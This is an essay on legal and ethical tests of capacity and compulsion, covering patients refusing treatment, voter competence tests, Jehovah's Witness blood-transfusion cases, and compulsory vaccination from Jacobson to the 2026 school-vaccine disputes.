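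Buchanan and Brock could reply that they want assessors to judge harm by the patient's own lasting aims, as far as these are known. Ms C's daughters said that she had always refused to grow old and that refusing treatment was just like her. Judged by those aims, her refusal looks less harmful, so she would need less competence under the scale. But the assessors would have to decide which of her aims were lasting. She had tried to kill herself two months earlier, after losing nearly everything she cared about, and a doctor could sincerely believe that she was in a crisis and not expressing her settled outlook.

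The critics' best evidence is that nobody seems to have questioned her capacity earlier, when she turned down medicine for her breast cancer because "it made her fat". Her reasons had not changed much, but this time her choice would certainly kill her, and she died later that month.

### Understanding an election

In 2000, Maine's constitution barred people from voting if they were under guardianship because of mental illness. Three women challenged the ban in a federal court, which called them Jane, Jill and June Doe. Jill Doe's psychiatrist thought she could not make responsible decisions about her psychiatric treatment but could understand an election and choose between candidates. During an examination by her psychiatrist, June Doe went through the ballot and said she would leave some questions blank because she didn't know about those issues.

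Singal (2001) held in *Doe v. Rowe* that the ban violated the US Constitution and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Jane and Jill Doe had already asked local judges to restore their right to vote. One judge agreed and another refused, so whether each woman could vote depended more on her judge than on her understanding. Singal concluded that Maine had excluded people because of a "stereotype rather than any actual relevant incapacity", as quoted in the Bangor Daily News. Maine's voters had declined to repeal the ban in 1997 and 2000, and in 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Question 8* (2023), 53 percent voted to leave the unenforceable clause in their constitution.

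The case also supplied the standard that a person has the capacity to vote if she understands the nature and effect of voting well enough to make an individual choice. Working with Richard Bonnie and Jason Karlawish, Paul Appelbaum of the MacArthur study turned this standard into a short interview, and they published the results in 2005. The interviewer asks the person to imagine that it is election day and two candidates are running for governor, then asks what people will do that day to pick the governor and how anyone will know who has won. The interviewer then describes the candidates' positions and asks which candidate the person would vote for.

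They tried it on 33 people with Alzheimer's disease, and it took less than five minutes. People with very mild or mild disease generally did well, and people with severe disease generally did badly. People with moderate disease varied widely, so that diagnosis is weak evidence of whether someone can vote. The sample was small, but the pattern resembles the one among patients with schizophrenia. The researchers also asked people to give reasons for their choice, though the *Doe* standard doesn't require any.

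The interview requires no knowledge of real politics. Someone who can't name the governor, or who picks a candidate for his clothes, can pass it as long as he knows that the candidate with more votes wins. Britain developed a careful test of competence to refuse an amputation but has none for voting. In 2006 Parliament abolished the old rule that a person's mental state could make her legally incapable of voting.

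### Literacy tests and voter examinations

From the 1890s, Southern US states required people to read or interpret a passage of the state constitution before they could register to vote. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the US Supreme Court described how registrars gave white applicants easy passages and helped them with the answers. One white man in Louisiana passed by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH". A Mississippi registrar rejected six black applicants with university degrees. By 1964, only 6.4 percent of eligible black people in Mississippi were registered. Congress suspended the tests in much of the South in 1965 and later banned them nationally.

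The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to be ruled by incompetents. He would bring back voter examinations in a fairer form, testing basic facts about government and perhaps some elementary social science. He argues that literacy tests do not discredit this idea, because the officials who ran them wanted to exclude black people rather than people who were uninformed. He would let ordinary citizens decide what counts as competence, because he thinks most people can describe a good voter even if they are not good voters themselves.

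A machine could mark his exam, which would prevent the favouritism of the Mississippi registrars. But someone would still have to choose the questions, and a party that knows which questions its opponents tend to get wrong would have a strong reason to include them. Even an honestly written exam would exclude more poor people than rich ones, because political knowledge tends to rise with education and income.

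Brennan has also discussed a design that deals with part of this problem. Everyone votes, takes a quiz and states their income, race and so on. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had scored well. Suppose 600 poor and 400 rich voters vote on a tax. Sixty of the poor pass the quiz, and 65 percent of them want the tax, compared with 40 percent of the poor who fail. Half the rich pass, and 30 percent of the rich want the tax, both among those who pass and among those who fail.

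| Whose votes count | Support for the tax |
|---|---|
| Everyone's | 37.5% |
| Only those who pass | 38% |
| Everyone's, as if all had passed | 51% |

If people who fail an exam can't vote, the rich have 200 of the 260 votes and the tax loses. The statistical method gives the poor their full weight, and the tax becomes law although most of those who voted opposed it. But the method uses the views of 60 people to represent 600, and it assumes that the others would agree with them if they knew more. People who pass quizzes may differ from their neighbours in ways that the statisticians didn't measure.

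All these designs have a different purpose from a test of capacity. A capacity test establishes only whether someone can make a decision at all, and does not rank the people who pass. Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes openly ranks people who are all able to decide. An exam with a pass mark looks more like a capacity test, but its designers would set the mark wherever they expected it to produce better policies. If removing the lowest-scoring tenth of voters improves the results, removing the next tenth might improve them further, and the argument gives no reason to stop at any particular point.

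The two kinds of test would also exclude very different numbers of people. In the MacArthur study, 96 percent of the community group performed adequately. In a 2018 survey by the Woodrow Wilson National Fellowship Foundation, only 36 percent of Americans passed a quiz based on the test for new citizens. They had no reason to prepare, and many more would pass if their vote depended on it, but the quiz would still test what they knew beforehand. Ms C did not have to know how kidneys work before she could refuse dialysis. Her doctors had to tell her what mattered, and the legal test was whether she could use that information. A comparable test for voters would start with an explanation of the issues and then check whether they had followed it.

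An epistocrat can accept all of this and say that patients are the wrong comparison. Ms C's refusal killed only Ms C, though it also hurt her daughters, whereas a bad vote helps to impose a bad government on everyone else. People have to show that they can drive or perform surgery well before they are allowed to, because other people suffer if they can't. If Buchanan and Brock may raise the threshold to protect a patient from herself, the case for raising it to protect other people looks stronger. Singal himself saw that votes affect others. In 2000, before he had heard the full case, he refused to let the three women vote immediately. The Bangor Daily News reported his reasoning that if the ban proved valid, nobody could remove their votes from the count.

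This is a good reason to care about how well people vote, and it shows that a voter can't simply claim a patient's veto. But it isn't enough to justify the epistocrat's exam. A driving examiner has nothing to gain from failing a learner, whereas the people who write a voter exam may keep or lose power depending on who passes. A learner who fails can also take the bus, but a citizen who fails must still obey the laws that other people choose.

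A citizen excluded from voting also loses a protection that a patient without capacity keeps. The English Act requires whoever decides for such a patient to act in her best interests, and a court can check that they do. Voters who pass Brennan's exam would owe no such duty to those who fail, and could vote to tax them more heavily or close their schools. Because votes put more at stake for other people than patients' choices do, asking more of voters than of patients may be justified, but an exam would also put those who fail it at greater risk from how others vote.

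## Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusion

Some patients clearly have capacity but refuse treatment because of a belief that their doctors think is false. Many of the court cases involve Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian movement that began in the United States in the nineteenth century and now has about nine million members. Witnesses want modern medicine, including surgery, but without blood transfusions.

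Jehovah's Witnesses base their refusal of blood transfusions on a passage in the Acts of the Apostles that tells Christians to "abstain from blood". Jews and other Christians have read this as a rule about food, according to Boston 25 News' *Jehovah’s Witnesses allow blood-derived products but keep ban on whole-blood transfusions*, but Witnesses apply it to transfusion as well. The organisation introduced its ban in 1945. From 1961 it could expel members who knowingly accepted blood, and it told other members to shun them, as Pulse's *Jehovah’s Witnesses change blood policy again* (2026) explains.

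The ban became much narrower in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Jehovah’s Witnesses ease policy on transfusions* (2026) reported that in March the Governing Body, which sets the organisation's doctrine, let members decide whether to have their own blood stored before an operation and returned to them. In September the Governing Body let them decide whether to accept red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets from other people. The official announcement, Jehovah’s Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, justifies this by saying that the Bible does not comment on such decisions. Members must still refuse whole blood, but Mehta (2026) points out in *Jehovah’s Witnesses just gutted their deadly blood transfusion policy* that most patients receive only the component they need.

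### The card in Georgette Malette's purse

In June 1979 a car crash in Ontario killed Georgette Malette's husband and left her barely conscious and bleeding heavily. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database, a nurse at the hospital found a signed but undated card in her purse. On it, Malette identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness, refused blood under any circumstances, and said she understood what this might mean. Dr Shulman, who was treating her, knew about the card and began with fluids that contained no blood. When she got worse, he decided that she would die without a transfusion and gave her one. Her daughter arrived and told him to stop, but he continued.

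Malette recovered and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had treated her competently, but held him liable for battery and awarded her $20,000 for mental distress. Shulman appealed, arguing that he could not have known whether the card still reflected her wishes. He said she might have changed her mind, signed it under pressure from her family, or never understood the risks. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal found that he had no evidence for any of this. Doctors may normally treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because they can assume she would agree, but Malette had signed her card to tell them that she wouldn't agree in exactly this situation.

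American courts had already protected Witnesses who could speak for themselves. Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) describes the case of Bernice Brooks, who had told her doctors that she would not accept blood. A court appointed someone to consent for her, and the doctors gave her a transfusion. In 1965 the Illinois Supreme Court reversed the order.

But a Michigan court ruled against Cindy Werth, whose case resembled Malette's. About two months before she gave birth to twins in 1986, Werth signed a hospital form refusing blood, and her husband signed another when she was admitted. She bled after the delivery, and doctors put her under a general anaesthetic for a procedure they expected to be minor. The bleeding got worse. The anaesthetist, Michael Taylor, learned that she was a Witness and gave her red cells anyway. In *Werth v. Taylor* (1991), the Michigan Court of Appeals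 held that her refusals did not cover the emergency because they were neither contemporaneous nor informed, having been made when nobody thought her life was in danger.

The same could be said of Malette, who wasn't in danger when she signed her card. If only a refusal made in the face of death counts, a patient who arrives unconscious can never have made one. The Michigan court was right that a woman who signs a form while preparing for an ordinary birth may not be thinking about bleeding to death. Malette's card, by contrast, covered every circumstance. But Werth was awake before the anaesthetic, so her doctors could have settled the question, as Shulman could not, by telling her that the bleeding might kill her and asking what she wanted them to do.

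### Rosa Pindo Mulla's transfer to Madrid

Rosa Pindo Mulla, of Soria, Spain, did almost everything a patient can do to make her refusal of blood known. In August 2017, when she expected to need surgery for a fibroid in her womb, she signed an advance directive in front of three witnesses. In it she refused blood even if doctors thought she would die without it. She filed the directive in an official register that the hospital could consult.

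According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), she was in hospital in Soria with serious bleeding on 6 June 2018 and again refused a transfusion, this time on the hospital's own consent form. By the next morning her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, had fallen to 4.7 grams per decilitre, from 12.2 two days earlier. A doctor warned her that further bleeding could kill her, and noted that she still refused. The hospital then sent her 240 kilometres by ambulance to La Paz, a hospital in Madrid known for treating patients without transfusions.

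While she was on her way, three anaesthetists at La Paz hospital faxed a duty judge to ask what to do. They did not name her, and they wrote that she had verbally refused "all types of treatment", although she had refused only blood, and had done so in writing. The judge consulted a forensic doctor, who pointed out that nobody knew whether the patient was able to decide for herself, and a prosecutor, who saw no reliable evidence of a refusal. An hour after the fax, the judge authorised whatever treatment would save her life.

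Pindo Mulla arrived fully alert, as scored on the standard scale of consciousness, but nobody told her about the judge's order or the operation she was about to have. She thought the doctors were going to block the arteries that fed the fibroid. Instead, they removed her womb and gave her three transfusions of red cells. She later described the transfusions as "like a rape of my person".

A Spanish appeal court upheld the order. It held that a refusal had to be in writing, and the copy of the consent form that the hospital had given her lacked her signature. (She had signed the form, as both sides now accept. The hospital later gave her a signed copy, and nobody has explained the unsigned one.)

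In September 2024 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Spain had violated Pindo Mulla's right to respect for private life. It accepted that the doctors had saved her life and did not question their medical judgment, but it objected to how the Spanish authorities had reached the decision. The duty judge had not known about the written refusals, and neither the judge nor the appeal court had properly examined whether Pindo Mulla could still decide for herself. If she could, the doctors should have asked her, and if she couldn't, she had registered her directive for that situation.

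Spain argued that patients change their minds. Doctors at La Paz had seen people drop their refusal once they realised they were about to die, and Pindo Mulla had signed the hospital form when she still expected to be treated without blood. The chance that a patient has changed her mind is a good reason to ask her again, but nobody asked Pindo Mulla. The Grand Chamber said that the right to decide includes the freedom to keep to a decision or to change it.

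Spain's stronger argument was about the lack of time. The La Paz doctors said they had only minutes to assess the patient, and severe anaemia can cloud someone's mind without any visible sign. But they had known since that morning that she was coming and that she refused blood, so they could have looked for her advance directive or rung the two friends she had named in it to speak for her.

The judgment gives patients less protection than its result suggests. The judges said that the right to refuse is not absolute. In an emergency, doctors must be satisfied that the patient was competent and refused freely, that her refusal is clear and specific, and that it is still what she wants. If they have reasonable doubts that they can't resolve after reasonable efforts, they should save her life. Each country may also decide whether advance directives bind doctors. The award of 12,000 euros in compensation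 passed by nine votes to eight, according to Estonia's supreme court (Riigikohus, 2024).

Seven weeks later, the same court ruled against the family of Leif Lindholm, a Danish Witness who went into hospital in Odense in 2014 after a serious fall. According to Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah’s Witnesses and the right to refuse medical treatment* (2024), his daughter gave the staff his advance directive and a power of attorney that refused blood. He suffered a brain haemorrhage, and doctors gave him a transfusion while he was unconscious. CNE.news' *Danish court blood transfusion to unconscious Jehovah’s Witness was legal* reports that Danish law required a refusal of blood to be informed and to relate to "the current disease situation". In *Lindholm and the Estate after Leif Lindholm v. Denmark* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. Like the Michigan decision, Denmark's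 rule has the drawback of protecting patients mainly while they are awake.

The organisation's change of policy in September 2026 gives doctors a new reason to doubt cards signed before then. A member who wrote "no red cells" in 2020 may have been stating her own conviction or following a rule that no longer exists, and if she is unconscious she can't tell her doctors which. AJWRB (2026), a group that wants the blood policy reformed, says doctors must now establish these choices with each patient. Witnesses who still refuse red cells would be wise to sign a new card that says so.

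### Does it matter whether the belief is true?

None of these courts tried to decide whether God forbids transfusions. American courts are not allowed to, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ballard* (1944) that a jury may consider whether someone sincerely holds a religious belief, but not whether the belief is true. Shulman was liable even though he may well have been right that Malette needed blood, and even though most people would think she was wrong about what the Bible requires.

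The fallibility of doctors is hard to use as an explanation of the right to refuse a transfusion. One could argue that doctors' expertise does not extend to God, and that if the Witnesses are right, a patient who receives blood might lose eternal life. If eternal life is infinitely valuable, even a doctor who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that they are right should conclude that this risk outweighs the forty years the patient might gain. But the same reasoning would support giving blood to everyone, since there is also some tiny chance that God punishes people who refuse it. It would also make a patient's right depend on how terrible a punishment she feared. An atheist who refuses blood out of disgust would then have a much weaker claim, yet the law protects him equally.

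Mill's argument that people know their own good best is stronger. Pindo Mulla knew how she would feel about having someone else's blood in her body, and the surgeons apparently did not. But she refused blood because of what she believed about God, and she couldn't tell from her own feelings whether that belief was true.

Pindo Mulla received only red cells, which each Jehovah's Witness may now accept or refuse. Imagine a Witness who died in August 2026 because she refused red cells, but who would have accepted them in October after hearing that the policy had changed. It would be odd to say that in August she knew better than her doctors what was good for her, but they would still have wronged her by forcing the transfusion on her.

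A defender of Mill could reply that what was good for her in August included being faithful to God as she then understood him. That may be true, but she had told her doctors what she believed, so it doesn't show that she knew something they didn't. Her right to refuse makes more sense if it comes from her having the final say over her own body, which she can have even if she is wrong about God.

Plausibility still matters when doctors decide whether to question a patient's capacity. If a man refuses blood because he alone believes that donors are trying to poison him, his doctors will probably ask a psychiatrist to assess him. They are less likely to ask for an assessment of a Witness, even if they find her belief just as improbable. The usual defence is that his belief may be a symptom of illness, while she learned hers from a religion. This is reasonable, but it means that doctors examine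 a strange belief less closely when millions of people share it.

### The threat of shunning

Critics argue that some Witnesses do not refuse blood voluntarily. The neurologist Osamu Muramoto made this case in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* from 1998. He argued that members who accepted blood could lose their friends and family, and that the organisation discouraged them from hearing its critics. *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusions* quotes a Witness publication as saying that elders visit members in hospital "to help and encourage them". Their presence may make it hard for a patient to change her mind.

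Muramoto wanted doctors to question Witnesses about their refusal in private. Critics have proposed asking whether the patient realises that the organisation may soon permit what it now forbids, as it did with vaccination and organ transplants. This has looked like a better question since September 2026. Membership alone is a poor guide to what a patient wants. In one study of Witnesses admitted to hospital to give birth, 10 percent accepted whole blood, which the organisation forbade.

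Donald Ridley, a lawyer and a Witness, replied to Muramoto that members refuse blood out of obedience to scripture and their own conscience. Any serious commitment also involves some pressure. A Catholic priest who marries may lose his job, his home and many of his friends, but few people would call his celibacy involuntary. The comparison is weaker when a patient is bleeding and may have an hour to decide, rather than the years a priest can take.

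English law distinguishes persuasion from pressure that overwhelms a patient's will. In *Re T*, Lord Donaldson accepted that relatives may argue strongly with a patient, as long as the decision is still hers. Pindo Mulla's lawyers argued that a state needs evidence that a particular refusal was involuntary before overriding it. This seems right, because if the possibility of shunning were enough to invalidate a refusal, no Witness could ever make a valid one.

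A doctor can look for such evidence by asking relatives and elders to leave the room, promising confidentiality, and asking the patient what she would choose if nobody else would ever know. If she says she would accept blood, the doctor can give it. If she still refuses, fear of being shunned is probably not her reason. It does not seem to have been Pindo Mulla's reason, because she still felt violated by a transfusion that surgeons gave her while she was unconscious, for which she would hardly have been expelled.

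The number of Witnesses who accept red cells under the new policy can't show how many used to refuse out of fear, so it can't test the critics' claim. Some who accept them now that they no longer face expulsion may have been afraid before. But members who sincerely trusted the Governing Body to interpret the Bible would also change their decisions when its interpretation changed.

### Parents who refuse for their children

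Witnesses may refuse blood for themselves, but courts regularly overrule them when they refuse it for a child who may die without it. In the United States the legal basis for this comes from *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a child labour case. Massachusetts had convicted Sarah Prince for letting her nine-year-old niece and ward help her distribute Witness literature, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Justice Rutledge wrote that "parents may be free to become martyrs themselves", but may not make martyrs of their children before the children are old enough to choose.

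Handing out magazines hardly makes a child a martyr, so one can agree with Rutledge's principle and still think the court was too hard on Prince. The principle fits transfusions much better. Bioethics Today gives the example of Angelica Niebla, whose parents objected to transfusions when she was 12 and again when she was 15. Both times, social workers in San Diego obtained emergency orders that allowed doctors to give her blood. A federal appeals court rejected the family's constitutional claims in 1992.

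Malette could refuse blood because the body was hers. Parents can't use this argument, because they are deciding about someone else's body. But this is only part of the explanation, since parents make decisions for their children all the time, about school, food, religion and most medical treatment, and courts seldom interfere. They have this power so that they can look after the child, and a court can take a decision away from them if it would do her serious harm. (Voters also decide for other people, which makes them more like parents than like patients in this respect.)

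Someone who speaks for an adult may be in a different position from a parent who speaks for a baby. If the doctors had phoned Pindo Mulla's friends, the friends would have reported a decision she had already made. A baby has made no such decision and may grow up to reject its parents' religion.

### Teenagers who refuse for themselves

Cases involving teenagers are harder because teenagers may share their parents' faith and refuse blood themselves. In 1990 an English judge, Mr Justice Ward, had to decide whether doctors could give blood to E, a 15-year-old with leukaemia. E and his parents were Witnesses, and all three refused transfusions. In *Re E*, Ward found that E was intelligent enough to make decisions about his own well-being, but did not fully grasp how he would die or how much he and his family would suffer. Ward also thought E's convictions might weaken as he grew older, and he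 authorised the transfusions.

E's convictions did not weaken. When he turned 18 he refused blood, as any adult may, and he died.

E's later refusal counts against Ward's guess about his faith. For over two years, doctors had been free to give E treatment that he believed God forbade, and he still died. But if Ward had let him refuse at 15, E would probably not have lived to reconsider the decision as an adult. Ward's reasoning was weaker in requiring E to understand what dying would be like. Few adults who refuse treatment could meet that standard, and the law doesn't require it of them.

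The Supreme Court of Canada considered a younger patient in *A.C. v. Manitoba* (2009). A.C. was 14 and had Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, when she came into hospital bleeding in 2006. She had signed an advance directive refusing blood, and psychiatrists reported that she understood her illness and what might happen if she refused. A judge authorised transfusions anyway. Under Manitoba law, courts could order treatment that was in the best interests of a patient under 16. If the patient was 16 or older, courts could override a refusal only if the patient could not understand the decision or its consequences. A.C. received blood and recovered.

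The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to one. Justice Abella, who wrote the main opinion, said that judges must give a young person's views more weight as her maturity increases, and that some patients under 16 may be mature enough to have the final say. Judges should consider how serious the treatment decision is, whether the patient's views are stable and reflect her core values, and whether her family and social ties leave her able to judge independently. Judges should therefore look into pressure from a religious group when the patient is a child, even without the specific evidence they would want before overriding an adult.

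Justice Binnie dissented, arguing that once a young person has shown she is mature enough to decide, the state has no good reason to override her because of her age. His objection is hard to answer if an adult's right to refuse depends only on capacity. Abella's approach partly meets it, but has the same problem as Buchanan and Brock's sliding scale, because a judge who thinks a refusal is disastrous can always require more maturity.

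English courts have gone further than Manitoba's law. In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld orders that allowed doctors to give blood in an emergency to two Witnesses aged 16 and 17, although both had capacity. A court can therefore overrule an English Witness the day before her eighteenth birthday but not the day after, even if her faith and her understanding of her illness are unchanged. The usual justification is that people need protection until some fixed age, and that a clear rule spares dying teenagers a dispute about how mature they are. That is a reasonable defence of an age limit, but anyone who makes it has to accept that some of the patients who are overruled are as able to decide as adults.

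## Henning Jacobson's vaccination and public health compulsion

Georgette Malette's refusal of blood risked only her own life. Someone who refuses a vaccine during an epidemic may also infect his neighbours, and American courts have long allowed the state to punish him for refusing. The leading case began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1902.

Smallpox killed 270 people in Boston between 1901 and 1903. On 27 February 1902, with cases rising in neighbouring Cambridge, that city's board of health ordered all inhabitants to get vaccinated unless they had been successfully vaccinated in the previous five years. The vaccine was free. State law allowed the board to give this order if it thought public health required it, and set a $5 penalty, well over $100 in today's money, for adults who refused.

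In March the board's chairman, Dr Edwin Spencer, visited Henning Jacobson, the pastor of a Swedish Lutheran church, who refused the vaccine. Jacobson had been vaccinated against smallpox in Sweden at age six and said that it had caused him "great and extreme suffering". The city prosecuted him. At his trial he offered to prove that vaccination often caused serious injury and sometimes death, that nobody could tell in advance whom it would hurt, and that his son had also reacted badly. The judge excluded all of this evidence, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). The court fined Jacobson $5 and ordered him held in custody until he paid.

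The law did not allow anyone to vaccinate Jacobson against his will. The highest court in Massachusetts said so when it upheld his conviction, adding that the worst he faced was the penalty. This mattered at the time because newspapers reported that police in Boston were holding homeless men down while doctors vaccinated them.

The US Supreme Court ruled against Jacobson by seven votes to two. In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that liberty does not include a right to act "regardless of the injury that may be done to others", and that a community may defend itself against an epidemic. Jacobson's evidence could not help him because he had not offered to prove that vaccination would be unsafe for him at the time. Harlan added that courts could still protect an adult whose health made vaccination cruel. That exception is sensible, but the jury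 never heard about Jacobson's bad reaction to vaccination in childhood, which was at least some evidence that he might react badly again.

Harlan based Jacobson's duty to obey on the legislature's authority, not on doctors' greater knowledge. Some doctors thought vaccination useless or harmful, and Harlan held that the legislature, rather than a court or jury, had to choose between their theory and the opposing one. He quoted with approval a New York decision that legislators may act on what the people believe will promote the common welfare, "whether it does in fact or not". He presumed that the board's members had been chosen for their fitness to judge such matters, but their authority came from a statute passed by elected legislators.

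### Harm to others

John Stuart Mill's harm principle is the usual justification for laws like this one. Mill held that society may use force or punishment against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. He wrote that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant," so his principle would not justify fining Jacobson merely because vaccination was good for him. Harm to others is necessary to justify compulsion, but it is not always enough. Someone who wins a job harms the other applicants, but Mill thought society was right to allow it. Whoever wants to compel vaccination must still show that the harm is serious enough and the penalty no heavier than necessary.

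Refusing vaccination can endanger people who have not chosen to run the risk. Wallace (2026) points out in *Florida Department of Health considers dropping 4 school vaccine requirements* that falling vaccination rates endanger babies too young to be fully vaccinated and people whose medical conditions prevent them from developing protection. Many other unvaccinated people are children whose parents decided for them. The objection that people who fear a disease can get vaccinated themselves would be a good one if vaccines worked perfectly and everyone could have them.

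The state punishes drunk drivers for the risk they impose on others, even when they get home safely. The same reasoning can apply to people who refuse vaccination, though most of them never infect anyone. The size of the risk a refuser imposes depends on how many people around him are immune.

### How much difference one refusal makes

Let *R* be the average number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a fraction *p* of the population is immune and people mix at random, that person infects an average of only *R*(1 − *p*) others. An outbreak dies out when this number is below 1, which happens when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*, the herd-immunity threshold. For a disease with an *R* of 5, the threshold is 80 percent.

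Measles spreads much more easily, and estimates of its *R* usually range from 12 to 18. With an *R* of 12, the threshold is 1 − 1/12, or 91.7 percent. Two doses of vaccine give 97 percent protection, according to The Korea Times' *US loses measles-free status after continued spread of the disease, WSJ reports* (2026). If that means 97 of every 100 vaccinated people are immune, a community has to vaccinate about 94.5 percent of its members (91.7/0.97). This is close to the 95 percent health officials recommend.

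Suppose an unvaccinated child catches measles abroad and brings it home. The table shows what happens on average, with the same assumptions, at four levels of vaccination. The two lower levels are those of Florida's schoolchildren a decade ago and in 2025–26 (WFIT, 2026).

| Vaccinated | People infected by each case | Further cases after five rounds of infection | Further cases in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
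| 98% | 0.59 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 4.2 | 16 |
| 94.1% | 1.05 | 5.7 | can keep growing |
| 88.9% | 1.65 | 29 | can keep growing |

In the last two rows, the outbreak may die out by luck, but otherwise it grows until the disease starts to run out of people to infect. The same refusal therefore does far more harm where fewer people are vaccinated, and the child is also more likely to catch measles at home there.

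People don't mix at random, and families who refuse vaccines often live near each other. Gulf News' *Measles resurgence ends elimination status in the US and Mexico* reports that the recent North American outbreaks began in close-knit Mennonite communities. In a school where only 70 percent of the children are vaccinated, each measles case would infect nearly four others, even if the statewide rate were 95 percent.

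This is a problem for anyone who relies on the harm principle alone. Where 98 percent of people are vaccinated, a single refuser puts others at little risk, so he can say that his refusal isn't harmful enough to punish. Harlan answered that if Jacobson could refuse, so could everyone else, which is an argument about fairness. With a threshold of 94.5 percent, about 5 in 100 people can go unvaccinated without letting measles spread. People whom the vaccine would injure have the best claim to those places, and a healthy refuser takes one that someone else may need. In the 2024–25 school year, 3.6 percent of American kindergarten children had an exemption from at least one vaccine, and in Idaho 15.4 percent did, according to KFF's *A Look at Recent Changes to State Vaccine Requirements for School Children* (2025).

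### Carrie Buck

The US Supreme Court later used *Jacobson* to justify a much worse form of compulsion, forced sterilisation. In 1924 Virginia passed a law that allowed state institutions to sterilise inmates whom they considered likely to pass on mental illness or "feeblemindedness". The first person chosen was Carrie Buck, a teenager who had just had a baby and was in the same institution as her mother. Buck later said that a relative of her foster parents had raped her.

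In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), eight of the nine judges allowed the sterilisation of Carrie Buck. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had voted with the majority in *Jacobson*, cited that case and wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". Doctors operated that October. Buck's school records, which historians found much later, show that she was an ordinary pupil, and her daughter made the honour roll before dying at the age of eight. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws of this kind.

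Holmes's comparison of sterilisation to vaccination was bad even if one accepts what the experts told the court. Jacobson could avoid vaccination by paying a $5 fine, whereas surgeons sterilised Buck. Smallpox was already spreading in Cambridge when Jacobson refused, while Virginia was trying to prevent the birth of people who might one day commit crimes or need public support. If a possible future cost to taxpayers counts as harm, the harm principle rules out almost nothing. The Cambridge order also covered nearly everyone in the city, including the people who made it, while Virginia's legislators faced no risk of sterilisation.

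But Harlan's opinion left room for the mistake. He let courts strike down a health law if it had no "real or substantial relation" to health or plainly violated basic rights, but he told judges to leave disputes about the science to legislators. In 1927 many respected scientists believed in eugenics, and one expert gave evidence about Buck's supposed hereditary defects without having met her. If a court defers to common belief about vaccines, it needs a separate reason to overrule legislators who act on a common belief about heredity. The strongest reason available was the patient's right to refuse surgery, which Cardozo had stated 13 years earlier in Schloendorff's case.

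### Vaccine rules in Europe and at work

European judges have approved vaccine requirements that, like Cambridge's, penalize refusal but do not allow vaccination by physical force. Czech law requires parents to have their children vaccinated against nine diseases. Pavel Vavřička refused three of the vaccines for his two teenagers, and the authorities fined him 3,000 crowns, about €110. Other families sued because nursery schools had turned away their unvaccinated children.

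In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held by sixteen votes to one that these penalties were justified. It emphasised that officials could not vaccinate anyone by force, that an adult faced only a single, modest fine, and that the excluded children could still go to school once they reached compulsory school age. Czech law also exempted children for medical reasons and, in rare cases, for reasons of conscience.

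One of the vaccines Vavřička refused was for tetanus, which people catch from dirt in wounds and not from each other. Under the harm principle, the risk of infecting others therefore can't justify a fine for refusing it. The court acknowledged that herd immunity is irrelevant to tetanus, but said that states could still require vaccination to protect people from serious disease. This is defensible for children, for the same reason that courts can order a blood transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness's baby. Fining an adult for refusing his own tetanus shot would be paternalism.

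In January 2022 the US Supreme Court considered two COVID-19 vaccine rules made by federal agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had told employers with at least 100 workers to require either vaccination or a mask and a weekly test. It expected the rule to save more than 6,500 lives in six months. In *NFIB v. OSHA*, the court blocked the rule by six votes to three. The majority said that Congress had given OSHA power to regulate workplace dangers, whereas people could also catch COVID-19 at home, at school or at sporting events.

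On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the court voted five to four to let the health secretary require vaccination for staff at hospitals and other facilities funded by Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. Congress had told him to set conditions that protect patients, and the rule was such a condition. Both decisions depended on what Congress had authorised, and neither overturned *Jacobson* or recognised a constitutional right to refuse a vaccine.

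The justices in the OSHA case disagreed about who should decide. Justice Gorsuch wrote that a question this important belonged to the states and Congress, and that otherwise unelected officials could govern in their place. The three dissenters replied that the court was replacing an expert agency's judgment with its own. They said the agency answers to a president whom voters can remove, while judges know little about workplace safety and answer to nobody.

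### School vaccines in late 2026

All 50 American states require certain vaccines for school, and 45 allow exemptions for religious or personal reasons, according to *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (KFF, 2026). California, Connecticut, Maine, New York and West Virginia allow only medical exemptions. In January 2025, West Virginia's governor ordered officials to accept religious objections, but *West Virginia school vaccine requirements remain in effect as legal challenge continues* (Fields, 2026) reported in July that the order was on hold. *W.Va. Supreme Court could hear oral arguments in compulsory vaccine lawsuit appeal* (News and Sentinel, 2026) reported in October that the state's supreme court wanted to hear argument in the case.

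These disputes now take place during the worst American measles outbreaks in more than thirty years. In November 2026, the United States lost its official status as free of continuous measles transmission. By then, Gulf News had counted more than 5,400 cases and ten deaths that year.

The legal challenges mostly concern religion. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) describes the case of James Childs, whose son could not start eighth grade in Maine without the required vaccines. Childs considers some vaccines sinful because of a link to abortion. NPR says he offered no evidence for the link, but manufacturers grow the rubella and chickenpox vaccines in cell lines that came from abortions in the 1960s. On 3 December the US Supreme Court refused his emergency request, though Justices Alito and Gorsuch would have granted it. Maine's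 law remains in force, but the refusal does not finally settle whether it is constitutional.

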